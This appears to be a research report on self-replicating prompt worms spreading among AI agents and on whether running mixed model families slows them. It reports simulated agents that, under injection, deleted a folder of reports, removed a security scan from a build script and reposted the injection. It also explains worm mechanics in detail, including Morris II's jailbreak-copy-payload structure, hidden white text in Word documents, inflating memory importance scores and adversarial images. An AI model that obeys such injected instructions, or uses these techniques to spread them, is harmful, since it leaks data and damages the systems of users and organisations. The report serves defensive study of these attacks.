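# Self-replicating prompt worms in networks of AI agents that run on different models

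## What is a self-replicating prompt, and what makes a network of agents mixed?

A self-replicating prompt is an input, usually text and sometimes an image, that makes an AI model reproduce it, or something equivalent, where another model will read it. Most examples also carry a payload, an instruction to do something else the attacker wants, such as leak a file or run a command. A prompt worm is a self-replicating prompt that keeps spreading from one AI system to the next without further action by the attacker. The name comes from the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help.

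Researchers have built prompt worms in the laboratory since 2024, mostly in networks where every system ran the same model. Outside the laboratory, a network can easily contain several models. One company's email assistant may run a model from OpenAI, its supplier's may run one from Google, and a hobbyist's assistant in the same chat channel may run an open model from DeepSeek. A crop disease often does less harm in a field of several varieties than in a field of one, and mixing models might limit a prompt worm in the same way. Whether it does depends on what the worm needs from each system it passes through, and on how much of that changes from one model to another.

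### What an agent reads

A language model takes in a sequence of text, divided into short units called tokens, and writes a continuation. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time. An agent combines a model, which can only write text, with software called the agent framework, which turns some of that text into actions. When the model's output calls for it, the framework runs a command, opens a web page or sends a message, and adds the result to the context window. These abilities are called the agent's tools.

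*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical design of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Each OpenClaw agent has a folder of plain-text files that hold its personality, operating rules and notes. A new session starts with an empty context window, so the framework first loads these files, which give the agent a persistent memory that carries over between sessions. OpenClaw gives all of this text the same level of trust and does not check where any of it came from.

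An agent with thousands of stored emails cannot load them all into its context window, so the framework uses retrieval, searching the store for passages relevant to the task and copying those in. A text can therefore sit unread for weeks, then enter the context window when somebody asks about a related subject. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recounts how Morris II, an early prompt worm for email assistants, reached the model through retrieval.

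### Instructions and data in one stream

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩ in *SoK*, a survey that sorts attacks by how their text works on the model. The system prompt, s, is where a developer or operator sets out the agent's job, and u is the user's message. Everything else the agent reads is d, including web pages, tool results, memory and messages from other agents. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work with. But all three arrive as tokens in one context window, and any token can affect what the model does next.

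Prompt injection exploits this: an attacker puts text into u (direct injection) or d (indirect injection), and the model acts on it as though somebody with authority had written it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. Worms mostly depend on indirect injection, because each new victim receives the prompt in something that another agent wrote or forwarded.

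Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solved this by setting the structure of a command before the user's input goes in, so that the input cannot become part of the command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution does not carry over because natural language lacks a grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser tell code from data. Developers put markers around untrusted text and label it as data. This helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that it creates no hard boundary. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

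Any given injection may still be unlikely to work. Damianakis and Psounis gathered the entries to two public attack competitions and found that only about 2% of the distinct texts had achieved their goal. Someone trying to break into one system can keep trying, because they lose little from each failed attempt. Spreading a worm is harder because the text that worked on the first agent also has to work on the second and third, without the attacker there to rewrite it.

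Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, whereas an indirect injection comes from a third party. By Damianakis and Psounis's definitions, the two overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a translation tool write computer code is only an injection, because safety training does not forbid code. If a model has no system prompt, coaxing forbidden content out of it is only a jailbreak, because there is no application to subvert. A jailbreak that also spreads from agent to agent is called an infectious jailbreak.

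A worm that asks only for routine-looking actions may never trigger a refusal, so a network of differently trained models may not resist it even if some of them refuse more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents that wrote the worm into their own settings often reasoned coherently that they were making a legitimate configuration update.

### One harmless note, followed from agent to agent

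In a hypothetical case, someone emails a note to a company's AI assistant. The note contains instructions for every assistant that reads it to end its summaries with a line about whales and copy the whole note underneath.

1. Exposure: the assistant opens the email in order to summarise it, and the note enters its context window.
2. Adoption: the model treats the note as an instruction. This step can fail. The model may simply report that the email contains an odd request about whales, and then nothing further happens.
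3. Storage: the assistant saves the note in its memory file as a standing rule for summaries. The session ends and the context window empties, but the next morning the framework loads the file and the note is back. The memory file has become a carrier, as the email was before it.
4. Reproduction: the assistant writes a summary of some unrelated meeting, with the whale line and a full copy of the note at the end.
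5. Transmission: the summary goes to a channel that a supplier's assistant also reads. If that assistant adopts the note in turn, the worm has made one hop.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, trace much the same cycle in real frameworks and emphasize the order of its middle steps. Attacker-influenced text goes into a file, a later read loads it into the model's context, and the model does something harmful only after that read. They write this as W ≺ R ≺ A, for write, read and action. The write alone does nothing, so a file can look inert until it is loaded. An agent can also pass the note on without storing it if it answers a message immediately, but it will not retain the note in its next session.

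The copying in step 4 resembles a quine, a program whose output is its own source code. A quine can't simply contain a quoted copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The usual solution is to store one piece of text and print it twice, once as quoted data and once as code. The whale note is also used in two ways, since the model follows it as an instruction and copies it as data. Copying the note is easier than writing a quine, which by convention may not read its own source file. The note is already in the context window, so a request to copy it is enough. The lack of a boundary between instructions and data therefore makes replication easy, as well as allowing the injection.

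A prompt worm tolerates more errors than a quine, because a model can act on a paraphrase, while a quine with one wrong character will usually fail. Errors can still stop the worm. Agents summarise what they pass on, and the chain ends if a summary keeps the part about whales but drops the request to copy the note.

Sometimes the software around a model, rather than the model itself, copies the prompt. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes worms that spread because a shared store keeps incoming text word for word from worms that spread because one agent persuades another to adopt an idea and pass it on. One of the paper's test ideas concerns whale welfare, but it is unrelated to the note above. Replacing the model can change whether an agent adopts a prompt and how faithfully it rewrites it, but a database that stores every email verbatim will still do so.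 In such a system, a resistant model may ignore the note and still leave it where a more compliant model will find it.

In these cases, only text or an image travels. Some other self-replicating systems bring their own model with them, so it matters little which models their victims run. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes malware, built at the University of Toronto, that hacks into machines and runs its own language model on those with suitable processors. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), from a group at Fudan University, tested whether an AI system could install a working copy of itself on another device.

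### Ways for agents to differ

In this report, a mixed network is one whose agents run models from different families. A model family is the set of models that one developer has built from a common line of training, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Agents that use the same family can still run different versions. In a same-model network, every agent runs the same model. Agents in either kind of network can also differ in their frameworks, system prompts, and permissions to write files, send messages or run commands.

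Two agents can run different models in the same framework or the same model in different frameworks, and these differences are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues tested them in separate experiments. In the first, they ran five models in OpenClaw and counted an attack as successful if the worm wrote itself into the agent's settings, executed its payload after a restart and then passed itself on. The success rate ranged from 84% of trials for Minimax-M2.5 to 40% for Kimi-K2.5. In the second, they kept Minimax-M2.5 but changed the framework to Hermes Agent, which other developers had written independently. Hermes's scanner blocked every original payload of a worm that travelled in a malicious add-on. After the researchers adapted the worm, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% in OpenClaw with the same model.

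Zha and Wang got a worm to travel three hops across different frameworks through a shared messaging channel, without adapting it to each framework. They also compared two models from different developers, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and both complied with the attack 100% of the time. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a variety of models will protect a network, but they tested only these two models, and each one separately.

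Permissions and system prompts can matter as much as the model. When Zha and Wang stopped an agent from sending messages, the worm stayed in its files but could not spread. When they blocked file-writing instead, the worm spread but did not persist. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost entirely immune to the ideas they tested. Two copies of the same model, only one of them warned, may therefore differ more in practice than two unwarned models from different developers.

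Testing models one at a time also misses how the prompt spreads between different models. The transmission probability is the chance that an infected agent infects a clean one in a single contact. It depends on the receiving model, which has to adopt the prompt, and often on the sending model, which has to write a copy that the receiver will adopt. Five models make 25 ordered pairs of sender and receiver, and same-model tests cover only five of them. In a large, evenly mixed network, about four in five contacts would be between different models.

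Those other pairs may behave differently. Damianakis and Psounis, drawing on earlier work, note that a model's particular weaknesses depend more on its family and training than on how capable it is. If so, transfer (the success of an attack on a model it was not built for) should be imperfect. Experiments would have to measure how imperfect it is, and a worm needs only enough transfer to keep spreading.

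### Slower, smaller or stopped

Suppose the whale note would reach all 100 agents of a same-model network within a day, and someone then switches half of them to another model family. If the new models adopt the note less often, but still sometimes, mixing may only slow the worm, so that it takes a week to infect all 100 agents. If the new models never adopt it, mixing may cap the worm's reach at the 50 agents still on the old model. To stop the worm, mixing would have to make contact between susceptible agents so rare that each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average (a reproduction number, R, below 1). The note would then die out after a few hops, with most of the 50 susceptible agents still clean.

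A week's delay helps a team that can monitor its agents and reset them, but is of almost no use to a team that can't do either. A cap of 50 infected agents helps little if one of them is the agent with access to the payroll. Both the delay and the cap apply only to one particular note. If an attacker writes another that works on both model families, the network is in effect a same-model network again.

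## How have self-replicating prompts spread through email, documents and messages?

The first worm designed for networks of AI assistants travelled by email. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) named it Morris II in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They ran it only in a laboratory, on an email assistant of their own. In March 2024, the security writer Schneier reprinted the abstract of the paper's first version in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*. At that time, the worm also had a variant that travelled inside an image.

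### How Morris II gets from one mailbox to the next

Morris II targets assistants that store incoming emails and consult them when writing. The attacker sends one email and doesn't need to know which model the assistant uses or how it searches the stored emails.

1. The assistant adds the email to its retrieval store, as it does with any other.
2. Later, the user asks for a draft of a reply or a new message, and retrieval may bring the worm into the model's context window along with related emails.
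3. The model writes the draft. If it obeys the worm, it also adds private details from the other emails and a full copy of the worm.
4. The user sends the draft. The recipient's assistant puts it in its own store, and the cycle starts again.

The model matters only in step 3, so a mailbox can hold the worm even if its own model would never obey it.

Cohen and colleagues define a self-replicating prompt by what a model G does with it:

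G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

The sign ‖ joins pieces of text. The worm consists of a jailbreak (j), an instruction to copy (r) and an instruction to do something harmful (m). The harmless text around it (pre and suf) changes with every email. The term p₂ is whatever the harmful instruction produced, here a list of private details. Because the output contains j, r and m unchanged, it can serve as the input for the next assistant.

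Each victim's stolen details leak to whomever the victim happens to write to next, not to the attacker, because the model controls only the wording of an email and the email application determines the recipient. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could make the worm's own text invisible but that the leaked details would still show. Morris II therefore depends on users who send drafts without reading them, or on assistants that send email on their own.

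### How often it copied itself

For their main test, Cohen and colleagues took 20 employees from a public archive of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They gave each employee a store of 100 real emails plus the worm. Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 emails: replies, expanded versions of short drafts, and new emails based only on a subject line. With 20 emails in the context window, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts contained both the worm and some private data. The rate was lower for emails based only on a subject line, because the search fetched the worm less often.

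The 20% is the product of three rates: how often the search fetched the worm, how often the model copied it exactly, and how often the model added private data. The first rate depended on the harmless paragraph at the top of the email and on the embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a search can compare meanings. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the store, the search fetched the worm between 19.5% and 77.1% of the time, depending on the opening paragraph. At 60% of the store, the rate was 57.1% with Google's embedding model and 19.9% with the smallest embedding model tested. The language model had little effect on this rate, so two assistants with the same language model can differ a good deal in how easily they pass on a worm.

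Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. At that rate, R exceeds 1 if an infected assistant writes to more than five clean ones before anyone cleans its store, which an office worker could easily do in a day. But the 20 emails retrieved in the experiment were a fifth of each mailbox. In a mailbox of several thousand, far more emails would compete for those 20 places, so the real rate is probably lower unless the worm's topic comes up constantly.

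A second experiment tested whether the worm degrades as it is copied. Cohen and colleagues set up 50 chains, each of which passed through all 20 employees in a random order, and always put the worm in the context window so that retrieval could not fail. Whether the window held 10 emails or 100, more than 90% of the copies were still intact and leaking data at the eleventh hop. By the twentieth hop, the figure was between 40% and 80%, depending on the number of emails in the window. If losses accumulate at a constant rate, 90% after eleven hops means a loss of about 1% per hop. An outbreak may not require the worm to survive that many hops, because if each infected assistant infects three others, the worm reaches a thousand assistants in six hops.

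The researchers then repeated the chains with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten emails in the window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the worm and leaked data almost 100% of the time at every hop, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell to 64% by the twentieth hop. The worm therefore worked on models from three developers, but every assistant in a given chain ran the same model, so the experiment did not test whether the worm could spread from one model to another.

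The worm might have been able to spread between Gemini and Claude, because Cohen and colleagues counted a copy only if it matched the original exactly. A successful copy from Claude would have been the same text that Gemini received from another Gemini, apart from the ordinary email around it. A chain that alternated between the two models should therefore have done better than Gemini alone and worse than Claude alone. Cohen and colleagues did not test such a chain, and this reasoning does not apply to worms that models rewrite as they pass them on.

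### A detector that looks for copies

A worm of this kind can spread only if the model's output copies part of its input. Cohen and colleagues built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, that looks for this copying. It compares each draft with every email the model used to write it, using three standard measures of text overlap. A simple statistical classifier then uses the highest score on each measure to decide whether to warn the user. The detector doesn't use a language model and works the same way whichever model wrote the draft, so it would be convenient in a network of different models.

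The detector was tested on the same worm it had trained on, using drafts held back from training. It caught every copy and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of clean drafts. Cohen and colleagues also tried it on worms with other payloads and jailbreaks, and on a different collection of emails, from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. They report results for the classifier's default setting and for one strict enough to catch every worm.

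| Test by Cohen and colleagues | Worms caught, default setting | False alarms, default setting | False alarms if it must miss nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload that changes the writing style | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Phishing payload | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Advertising payload | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

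A defender doesn't have to catch every copy of a worm, only enough to push R, the average number of new infections each infected agent causes, below 1. Cohen and colleagues consider it essential to catch every copy. To do that for most unfamiliar worms, the detector would have to flag half or more of all clean drafts, which would make it useless.

If a worm would otherwise infect ten assistants from each host, a detector that catches 98.8% of copies would cut R, the average number of new infections per host, to 0.12. The 93.6% detection rate on the Clinton emails would cut it to 0.64. Both figures assume that users heed the warnings, which they may not do if one clean draft in eight sets off an alarm.

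A more serious weakness is that the detector relies on shared wording. A worm that had each model reword the instruction would leave much less overlap to detect. Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who know how it works, and they concede that it might fail.

### Agents that work together

Morris II moves between assistants that belong to different people. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, instead studied agents that work together on one task, where only the first reads outside content. That agent opens an email, a PDF or a web page and passes its work to others with roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. An injection in that content reaches the other agents only if the first one passes it on.

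The self-replicating prompt makes an agent drop its task, carry out the part of the payload that suits its role, and pass the prompt on. To steal data, for instance, the prompt has to spread from the agent that first reads it to one with access to a database, which adds the data to the message, and then to one that can write code, which sends the data out. In scams and other attacks on the user, the last agent leaves the prompt out of its answer so that the user does not see it.

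Lee and Tiwari compared this with an injection that did not replicate. It told the first agent to state a malicious instruction, which the second agent would then read, but it contained no request to keep passing anything on. They ran both versions with GPT-4o and with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The difference depended on what the agents could see:

- When every agent saw the full message history, replication raised the success rate of scams, malware and manipulated content by 13.92% for GPT-4o and by 209% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Data theft was an exception. Replication helped with three agents, but in longer chains the simpler injection did better by 8.48% on average, probably because copying the prompt gave each agent one more thing to get wrong.
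- When agents saw only part of the history, from the agents before them, the self-replicating prompt succeeded about 20% less often than with a full history. The simpler injection struggled to get beyond the second agent.

With partial histories, a single agent that fails to copy the prompt ends the attack, so one agent from a resistant model family might protect every agent after it. With a full shared history it would protect much less, because later agents could still read the prompt there. Lee and Tiwari did not test this. All the agents in each of their systems ran the same model, and both models came from OpenAI. They mention preliminary tests in which Claude showed similar weaknesses, but do not give full results.

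They also simulated a small town in which 10 to 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the prompt reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns in the 10-agent town and about 11 turns in the 50-agent town. If each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so infecting 10 agents takes at least four turns and infecting 50 takes at least six. The 10-agent average is close to that minimum, so the prompt must have spread in almost every conversation between an infected agent and a clean one.

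This happened only because the prompt also attacked the agents' memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, ranked by relevance, recency and an importance score from 1 to 10 that a model assigned. When Lee and Tiwari added a request for a high score to the infectious prompt, its average score rose from 1.94 to 10.00 with GPT-4o and from 1.00 to 9.84 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the request, the agents stopped recalling the prompt and the infection died out after three turns. The same model family both acted on the prompt and scored its importance. A scoring model from another family might have rated the prompt lower and stopped the spread, but only if it resisted the request better than these two models did.

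### Is a stronger model safer?

The attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari examined the failed attacks to find out why. They report that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often garbled the copy, did nothing or made some other error. They conclude that the more capable model is better at recognising an injection but more dangerous once infected, because it follows the instructions more precisely.

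The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The 66% and 9% appear to be shares of the failed attacks, not of all attacks. If so, attacks on GPT-4o that failed usually did so because the model ignored them, but this does not show that GPT-4o ignored attacks more often overall. Much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety seems to have come from its inability to carry out the attacks.

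This complicates the case for mixing models. A weak model might slow a worm by spoiling the copies it passes to stronger ones, but it would be a poor defense because it would also spoil ordinary work, and the protection would disappear with the next upgrade.

Both studies are early results on models that their developers have since replaced, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a model of late 2026 would comply. The routes they describe still exist wherever an assistant stores what it receives and copies stored text into what it sends.

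### A worm in Word documents

Prompt worms remained rare after 2024. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a survey of attacks published in January 2026, counts only three, among them AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a flaw that the security company Radware found in the feature that connects ChatGPT to email and other services. The flaw allowed worm-like propagation until OpenAI patched it on 16 December 2025. It was only in ChatGPT, so it is not evidence of spread between model families.

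In late July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed a worm that spreads through Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. The attacker hides instructions in a document as tiny white text on a white background. The user cannot see this text, but the model reads it because Copilot strips out colour and font size before processing the document (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*).

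If somebody uses the document as source material for a report, Copilot may treat the hidden text as part of the user's request, alter the report accordingly, and copy the hidden text into it. The report then carries the instructions, which Måløy says can spread further "even without the attacker's original document being present" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *AI Worming through Word*). Joos gives the example of a doctored market analysis from the internet that changes the figures in a company's financial report.

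This worm spreads only when a person picks an infected document as a source or template, so it probably spreads more slowly than one that travels by email. But it may last longer, because companies reuse templates for years. A user who checks the new report is also less likely to notice the worm than a user who checks an email infected with Morris II, where the leaked data appears at the bottom.

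Måløy published after 144 days of coordinated disclosure with Microsoft, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self-propagating worm-like attack*. The worm survived a patch and a model upgrade during that time, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. Microsoft had blocked specific prompts and moved Copilot to GPT-5, but a reworded payload got past both measures, Ground News' *Word worm crawls into Copilot, spreads chaos* reports.

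Copilot for Word was at both ends of every hop, so the demonstration shows spread within one product. Copilot's upgrade to a newer GPT model is better evidence of how mixing models affects spread. The weakness remained after the upgrade, but the attack needed new wording, and a copy already in a document cannot reword itself. In a company where half the staff had the old Copilot and half had the new one, one version of the worm might have reached only some of them, though an attacker willing to write a second version could still have reached the rest. Moving to a newer GPT model is also a smaller change than moving to another developer's model, so the case does not show how much mixing model families would help.

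### Self-replicating injections in OpenAI's training

OpenAI found self-replicating prompts by having one model search for them. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced an automated red-teamer, a model that looks for weaknesses in other models so that developers can fix them. GPT-Red trained over many rounds against defending models, earning rewards for successful attacks while the defenders earned them for resisting and still completing their tasks. The practice settings imitated web browsing, email, calendars and code editing, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026).

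On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the discovery to 27 June. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), which quotes the post at length, shows that OpenAI had asked for replication. In addition to meeting GPT-Red's usual goals, an injection had to make the target model repeat the injection in a public output channel.

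In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email about a training session. The email contained a request, with a routine-sounding excuse, to write the reply in Spanish and quote the whole message underneath. The agent did both, without the kind of jailbreak that Morris II relied on. Many email programs quote the previous message by default, so they would copy the injection whichever model the agent ran. The reply went back to the address that had sent the injection, so the injection would have needed other people on the thread, or a later message, to reach an uninfected agent.

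The other examples did more damage inside the simulation. An agent building a spreadsheet read a fake system warning in its data, deleted a folder of reports and copied the attack into a file. Another agent removed a security scan from a build script. In a longer attack through the messaging service Slack, an agent followed a series of messages that led it step by step away from its task, until it messaged other people and reposted the injection.

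In the email and file attacks, the attacker and its targets were all based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack attack, GPT-5.5 was both attacker and target. OpenAI's examples therefore involve only one model family, and the attacker had practised on the same model as its targets or on closely related models. The examples also don't show a full hop because, as Cross points out, one agent reproduces the injection in each, but no second agent reads the copy and reproduces it again. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulated tools.

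OpenAI has since added self-replication to the attacks it uses in training, and expects future models to resist it better. Its recent models already do well against prompt injection in general. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red successfully attacked nearly every model up to and including GPT-5.5, but that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection, the kind that worms mostly use.

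Scores like these are averages over many different attacks, but a worm sends the same text to every agent it reaches. If that text works on one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, it will probably work on many others in similar roles. A network of agents that all run the same model can therefore resist almost every injection and still let the rare successful one spread widely.

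## How can one image infect many agents, and does it work on other models?

Images can also act as worms. Many models accept images as well as text, and their agents can store and exchange images much as the assistants in the Morris II experiments stored and exchanged emails. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, built an infectious jailbreak from a single image. It looks to a person like an ordinary picture, or one with an odd border, but the model it was built to attack reads it as an instruction to write a harmful sentence that the attacker chose in advance.

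The simulated agents ran vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. Such a model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, a small connector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the reply. Two models can share one of these parts and differ in the others.

### From one album to the next

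Each agent has a personality (one is a snooty frog who likes nature), a record of its last three exchanges, and an album with room for ten images. In every round, the simulation randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs each questioner with an answerer.

1. The questioner's model writes a plan that describes which picture it wants to discuss.
2. A retriever compares the plan with every image in the questioner's album and picks the closest match. Gu and colleagues used CLIP, an embedding model from OpenAI that handles images as well as text.
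3. The questioner's model writes a question about the image.
4. The answerer's model sees the image and the question and writes an answer.
5. Both agents store the exchange as text. The answerer also adds the image to its album and, if the album is full, drops the oldest one.

An image has to be chosen in the step 2 comparison whatever the plan is in order to spread, and it has to make the models write the harmful sentence in steps 3 and 4 to do harm. In step 5, the software stores the image automatically by copying the file, so the model can't corrupt the copy as it could with Morris II.

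Gu and colleagues made the image by gradient optimisation. Someone who has a model's internal weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output, make the changes that help, and repeat until the image works. They optimised the image for the vision-language model and the retriever together, and used conversations from a clean network so that it would work in many contexts. Unlike Morris II, this attack requires knowing which model and which retriever the agents use.

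Two cruder attacks, a picture with a written order on it and an order planted in the chat history, infected no agents. But Lee and Tiwari's text prompt spread through a whole town of GPT-4o agents, so the cruder attacks probably failed more because of LLaVA-1.5, the small open model that most of these agents ran, than because text worms are generally weak.

### When the infection grows

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, and t the number of rounds. Gu and colleagues describe the spread with this equation:

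dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here β is the probability that a questioner carrying the image passes it to a clean answerer, and γ, the recovery rate, is the probability that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The term c(1 − c) appears because a new infection requires a carrier to meet a clean agent. It is divided by two because each round has half as many chats as agents, and the image moves only from questioner to answerer.

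Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents carry the image, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. In the next round, about 36 agents pick it up and 10 lose it, leaving about 126 carriers. Growth stops at 750 carriers, where 75 agents pick it up and 75 lose it each round. In general, if β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 2γ or less, the infection dies out however many agents had it at the start.

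This is the threshold R = 1. A carrier asks questions in half of all rounds and keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, so R = β/(2γ), which is 4 in the example. A defender could end that outbreak by raising γ above 0.4 or lowering β below 0.2.

The margin was wider in the simulated network. An agent receives a new image about every second round, so a ten-image album holds the infectious one for roughly 20 rounds, during which the agent asks about ten questions. Early in an outbreak, R is therefore about ten times β, and the outbreak would fail only if the retriever picked the infectious image less than one time in ten. When Gu and colleagues tried an album of only two images, the harmful sentence still reached 90% of agents at once, but it took about 23 rounds instead of 17 or 18. If the recovery rate were constant, the equation would predict a much lower maximum share of infected agents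 for such a small album. Recovery probably slows as the infection spreads, because agents keep receiving fresh copies of the image.

A carrier writes the harmful sentence with probability α, so if c is the share of agents that are carriers, the share that visibly misbehave is αc. The equation for c does not include α. If a model resists the order in the image, fewer agents misbehave, but the number of carriers need not fall, because an agent passes the image on whenever its retriever picks it.

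Some of the failed outbreaks fit this account. When Gu and colleagues made only very slight changes to the picture, the image sometimes kept spreading between albums at a high rate while fewer and fewer agents wrote the exact sentence. But many of the inexact outputs were still harmful, such as the full sentence followed by an irrelevant question about the colour of the sky, so these cases don't show how well the image would spread among agents whose model ignored it completely.

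### Up to a million agents

Most of the experiments used 256 LLaVA-1.5 agents and planted the image in one album. By round 24, about 98% or more of the agents were writing the harmful sentence at the same time. In the largest run, with about a million agents, the share came close to 100% after 27 to 31 rounds.

To save computing time, Gu and colleagues started that run with the same image in 1,024 albums rather than one. By their formula, starting from a single album would have added at least 14 rounds, which makes little difference to the conclusion. The time to infect a population grows with the logarithm of its size, so with perfect transmission a billion agents would take only about 14 rounds more than a million.

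In the simulation, agents meet at random and send each other a picture every time. Few real networks work like that, and an image that agents rarely fetch will spread slowly however well it is made. Ordinary handling of image files is a smaller obstacle. When the simulation randomly flipped, resized and compressed images, an image designed to withstand this still reached about 90% of agents, though it needed larger changes to the picture.

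### On a model the image was not built for

The method works on more than one model. Gu and colleagues also infected networks of agents running a larger version of LLaVA-1.5, and networks running InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from Salesforce. They then ran half the agents in a network on LLaVA-1.5 and the other half on InstructBLIP, and nearly all agents of both kinds became infected.

This experiment used a mixed network, but it did not test whether the image transfers to new models, because Gu and colleagues had fitted it to both models beforehand. It shows that mixing models gives little protection against an attacker who knows every model in the network and has its weights. The two language models were also related, since both descend from Meta's Llama. The weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, so an attacker can't fit an image to these models in the same way and has to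 hope that an image built on open models will also work on them.

In 2024, an image tuned to jailbreak one model seemed unlikely to work on others. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built from different combinations of encoders and language models. They tuned an image to jailbreak one model, then showed it to the others along with harmful requests. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how much the answers would help someone do harm.

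The image always worked on the model it was built for but had little or no effect on any other, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. An image fitted to eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no models outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues had to use near-copies to get any transfer at all:

- Some models had identical parts and identical starting weights, and differed only in that some had extra training data. The image raised the harmfulness score on these from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built for.
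- Longer training on the same data was enough to spoil the attack. An image built for a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, against roughly 30% with no attack.
- One model had the same encoder and language model as the target, but its builders had first trained the connector on its own. The image did not transfer to it.
- When the researchers fitted an image to eight near-copies together, it worked almost perfectly on most of the near-copies they had held back.

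They suspect that the connector matters a good deal. They also suggest that an image gives the optimisation too much freedom. With hundreds of thousands of values to adjust, it can find a solution specific to one model, whereas a short string of text leaves far fewer options. This would explain why breaking eight models took no more steps than breaking one, and perhaps why some text attacks have transferred better to other models.

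Other researchers had reported more success with transfer. Dong and colleagues misled Google's Bard chatbot in 2023 with images built on open models. Niu and colleagues claimed jailbreaks that transferred, but they counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal as a success. Schaeffer and colleagues put one of the published example requests to the same target model without any image and got nearly the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues say a better optimisation method might have changed their own results, and they do not claim that transferable images are impossible. Their models were also small by 2026 standards.

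The 2024 evidence suggests that an image worm would usually fail on another model family, and might even stop working after an update to the model it was designed for. The exception is a network whose agents all run on lightly modified copies of one open model. These agents could be similar enough for one image to work on all of them, even if the network's owner thinks of them as different.

The more recent *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about a defence, comes closer to testing a real mixture. Each agent ran either LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, and its retriever used either CLIP or Meta's DINOv2 as its encoder, with both selected at random. The paper reports that the infectious image "performs worse" in this network, but it shows the result as a curve and doesn't give numbers. This is some evidence that mixing slows an image worm, but the models and the retrievers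 varied together, so the experiment can't show which of them slowed it.

### Different models, same retriever

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether an image could make a model write harmful text. They did not test whether the retriever, which is separate from the model that answers, would keep picking that image out of an album. The worm needs that to happen in order to spread.

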